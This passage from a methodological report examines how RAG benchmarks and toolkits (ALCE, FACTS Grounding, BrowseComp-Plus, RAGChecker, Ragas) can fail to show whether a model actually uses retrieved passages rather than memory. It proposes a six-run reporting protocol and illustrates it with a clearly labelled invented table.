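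The precision rule can also reject useful citations. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only part of it. ALCE treats the second citation as redundant, although it is reasonable.

Gao and colleagues tested a system that did not use its passages. ChatGPT answered closed-book, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The table compares this with ChatGPT answering from five passages. Correctness is the share of reference answers or claims that the response contains, though on QAMPARI five correct items earn full marks.

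| Dataset | Correctness, with passages | Correctness, closed-book | Citation recall, with passages | Citation recall, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 15.5 |

The closed-book answers were more complete on two of the three datasets, so scoring correctness alone would have favoured the system that ignored its passages. Citation recall revealed the problem, but mainly because the citations were a poor match for the answers. Gao and colleagues found that closed-book text was often correct yet unlike any retrieved passage. A model with the passages in its input can choose a better citation for a claim that came from its training, and entailment checkers do no better than chance at identifying such claims.

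A system can also raise its citation score without changing how its model uses passages. Gao and colleagues generated four answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised citation recall on ASQA from 73.6 to 84.8 and left correctness unchanged. In a smaller sample that people also judged, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by 4.6, so about half of the automatic gain came from choosing answers that the automatic checker rated more favorably than people did.

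### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a test in which the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, instead of searching for one, and must answer a request using only that document. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the test has 1,719 examples and that Gemini 2.0 Flash was the first model to lead it, with a score of 83.6%.

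Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the requests but replaced the judges in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, so newer scores are not comparable with that figure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash now judge each response. A response counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The judges also disqualify responses too vague to meet the request. The final score is the average over the two judges.

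These are some of the December 2025 scores, in per cent. The other two columns come from separate tests in the same suite, one closed-book and one with a search tool.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book facts | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
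| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Memorized knowledge is not enough to do well at grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the closed-book test but only about half as high on grounding. Many requests, such as "What did the first circuit conclude?", also make little sense without the document.

The FACTS test penalises a model for adding facts that the document lacks, but it can't detect when a model recalls a fact that the document also contains. For example, one request asks which famous economists a text on economic systems mentions. A model could guess Adam Smith and Karl Marx without reading the text, and the judges should accept the answer if both names appear there. Running the same requests without their documents would show how often such guesses succeed. Unlike KILT's organisers, the FACTS team could add this run, because Kaggle, which hosts the leaderboard, runs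 the models itself.

The judges are also unreliable on individual responses. On a set of 320 responses, the Gemini judge matched human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. About 79% of the responses were grounded, so a judge that labeled every response grounded would have matched more often. Cheng and colleagues chose these judges using a measure that also gives weight to detecting ungrounded responses, and that judge would detect none.

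### Questions about recent or changing facts

A benchmark can also limit how much a model answers from memory by using questions about things the model is unlikely to have learned. FreshQA (2023) groups its questions by how often their answers change, and its strict scoring rejects a response that contains any outdated detail. CRAG (2024) also includes facts that change at different rates. It gives one point for a correct answer, none for declining to answer and minus one for a wrong answer.

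These rules discourage outdated answers and guesses, but they give full credit for a correct answer from memory. Whether a question tests retrieval therefore depends on the model's training data. Asking for the Eiffel Tower's new height was a good test in the spring of 2022, but it is a poor one for a model trained on text from 2025. Questions whose answers never change may not require retrieval even on the day they are released.

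*LiveBrowseComp* shows how much using recent questions can change scores. Besides its experiments on older questions, it introduces 335 new ones, each depending on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. All the models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, they scored from 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) to 43.2% (GPT-5.4), so nearly all of these scores depended on what the search returned. The same models scored 14 to 36 points higher on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved about 30% of the questions in each set, which suggests that the new ones are not simply harder.

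This protection lasts only until developers train models on later text, although models may take longer to learn obscure facts. *IRB* (2026), which uses questions about 2024 and 2025, found that models with more recent training data did only slightly better than the others when answering without retrieved passages.

Another approach is to remove questions that a model answers correctly without searching. The FACTS search test excludes those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer this way. But a stronger model may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory. Cheng and colleagues built their closed-book test from questions that five open-weight models had all failed, and Gemini 3 Pro still answered 76% of them.

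### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed collection

When an agent searches the live web, a better score can come from the agent, the search engine or a change in the pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes this uncertainty by giving every agent the same 100,195 documents. People checked the evidence for each of the 830 questions and marked the documents that contain the answer. The collection also includes many similar but unhelpful documents.

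A language model scores each final answer against the reference answer. Researchers can swap the retriever while keeping the agent and questions fixed, or skip the search and supply the evidence directly. The table shows per cent accuracy in the original August 2025 tests. BM25 is a keyword search method, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a vector-based retriever.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All labelled evidence supplied |
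|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

An agent that ignored its documents would score about the same in every column. GPT-4.1 gained 79 points from the first column to the last, which is strong evidence that its answers depended on the documents.

Better retrieval explains only part of the gap. In the ordinary runs, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for reading full documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. The agents also had to decide what to search for, and Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average.

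A single accuracy score on BrowseComp-Plus still doesn't show whether an agent used its documents, because recent models can answer many of the questions closed-book, as the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments showed. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports almost no usable memory of the answers in its own test, although its model could answer without retrieval most of the KILT questions it got right. The studies used different models and procedures, so one model's closed-book score is a poor substitute for testing another model. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *CORE* (2026) includes all 830 of its questions.

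### What "context utilisation" measures

Developers who test their own systems often use automatic toolkits. Two of these, RAGChecker and Ragas, report a figure called context utilisation but calculate it differently.

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, have a language model split the reference answer and the system's answer into claims. They then calculate

context utilisation = reference claims in both the passages and the answer / reference claims in the passages

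Context utilisation measures how completely an answer covers the relevant information in the passages. Like support, it compares texts, so it cannot establish that a model used the passages. Suppose a reference answer has five claims, the passages contain four of them, and a model that never reads the passages writes three of those four from memory. Its context utilisation is 3/4, or 75%, which is higher than the average score of any of the eight systems that Ru and colleagues tested (55% to 61%).

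RAGChecker also reports "self-knowledge", the share of an answer's claims that are correct but absent from the passages. This measure misses claims that the model learned in training if the passages also contain them. For GPT-4, self-knowledge fell from 3.4% to 1.4% when a better retriever replaced BM25, although the model itself was the same. GPT-4 may have used the new passages more, or those passages may have contained more of the claims it would have made without them.

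The Ragas figure measures the order of the passages. According to Ragas' *Context utilization*, a language model marks each passage as relevant to the answer or not, and the toolkit calculates

context utilisation = Σ_k (precision at k × v_k) / number of relevant passages

Here v_k is 1 if the passage in position k is relevant and 0 if not, and precision at k is the share of relevant passages among the first k. Ragas' *Context Precision* gives an example with the answer "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and two passages, one stating that fact and one about the Brandenburg Gate. The score measures the retriever's ranking, so with the same answer it is 1 if the Eiffel Tower passage comes first and 0.5 if it comes second.

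The names of such measures are easy to misread. For example, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes context precision, which uses the same formula with a reference answer, as measuring whether a model's outputs "rely on the input context".

Ragas has a separate faithfulness score, the share of an answer's statements that the passages support. Es, James and colleagues (2023) tested it on pairs of answers, one written with a Wikipedia page and one without. The score agreed with human judges on which answer was more faithful in 95% of cases. But the questions were about events after the model's training data ended, so the answers written without the page were likely to contain errors. The test therefore does not show that the score can detect when a correct answer came from the model's memory.

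### A reporting protocol

Reporting several runs of the same system would be more informative. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose two of the runs needed, one closed-book and one with gold passages. They consider a benchmark valid if models score poorly on the first and much better on the second. Older datasets do poorly by this standard. In their tests, GPT-5 answered 50% of the HotpotQA questions and 75% of those from QASC, a science dataset, without any passages. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports closed-book scores next to results with false passages, which shows how often a model could already answer correctly on its own.

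Together with the random-passage control and the controls from citation research, this suggests six runs:

1. Ordinary retrieval, which gives the headline score.
2. Closed-book answering, with the same number of attempts per question. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) found that closed-book models often match retrieval if they get enough attempts.
3. Random passages, equal in number and length to the retrieved ones.
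4. Gold passages, with a separate score for the questions that the model failed closed-book.
5. Substituted facts, on a subset that the model answers correctly closed-book. The editor puts a plausible false value in every passage and title.
6. An unedited control on that subset, with the same passages and scoring but the original values.

The instructions should allow the model to answer from memory in every run. Otherwise, the score with random passages would measure both whether the model uses the passages and whether it obeys the instructions. Evaluators should count refusals separately.

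The next table gives invented results for two systems that each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. The last four rows use 200 questions that both systems answer correctly without retrieved passages.

| Run | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 70% | 70% |
| Closed-book | 40% | 69% |
| Random passages | 38% | 69% |
| Gold passages | 90% | 71% |
| Gold passages, questions failed closed-book | 84% | 7% |
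| Substituted facts: gives the false value | 80% | 3% |
| Substituted facts: keeps the original value | 12% | 94% |
| Unedited control: gives the false value | 1% | 1% |
| Unedited control: keeps the original value | 96% | 97% |

System A uses its passages. It scores 32 points higher with relevant passages than with random ones, and when someone replaces a fact in a passage with a false value, it usually repeats that value. Chance doesn't explain this, because A almost never produces the false value when the passage is unedited. Better retrieval could add another 20 points.

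System B answers mostly from memory. Its first three scores alone would not prove this, because B might be using passages that repeat information it has memorized. If B had given the false value 80% of the time, it would count as using its passages, even though they added almost nothing to its accuracy.

B's repetition of the original values is also ambiguous, since it might have processed the false values and discounted them. The gold-passage run helps clarify this. B had no correct closed-book answer to repeat on the 310 questions it failed without passages, yet gold passages enabled it to answer only about 22 of them. A is the better choice for a developer who wants a system to answer from private files, although the two would rank equally on a leaderboard.

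### Objections to the protocol

The most practical objection is that four full runs and two on the subset require 4,400 answers, compared with 1,000 for the headline score alone. Using 300 questions for the closed-book, random and gold runs would reduce the total to 2,300. A score near 50% on 300 questions would have a margin of error of about six points, small enough to distinguish A from B but too large to detect a slight benefit.

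The extra runs are less of a burden for search agents, because two of them need no searching. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus with the better retriever, so those two runs would cost much less than usual.

Artificial edits are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues replaced the names in existing questions and passages with invented or obscure ones, which lowered GPT-5's closed-book score on HotpotQA from 50% to 1%. Their figures imply that its accuracy with gold passages fell from 84% to 43%. A drop this large suggests that some rewritten questions became harder or less coherent, although they conclude that their method preserves the difficulty of the reasoning. GPT-5 may also have relied on memory to answer the original questions, even when given the gold passages.

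The unedited control doesn't show whether an edit made a passage incoherent, so researchers should have people check a sample of the edited passages and should test small edits as well as large ones. Even then, the results are more useful for comparing systems on the same edits than for predicting what a model does with real search results. CUB pairs artificial passages with real ones, and a benchmark of recent facts needs no false values.

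The results of the protocol's runs should appear side by side, with no deduction for closed-book accuracy. Ranking systems by the benefit of retrieval would penalise models that already answer most questions correctly without it, since they have little to gain. For someone who only wants correct answers to common questions, System B is as good as A and may be cheaper to run without its retriever. Scoring each model on the questions it failed closed-book allows a fairer comparison of how well models use passages, although a model that answers more questions closed-book will be left with harder ones. Testing all the models on the questions that none of them could answer closed-book would remove that difference.
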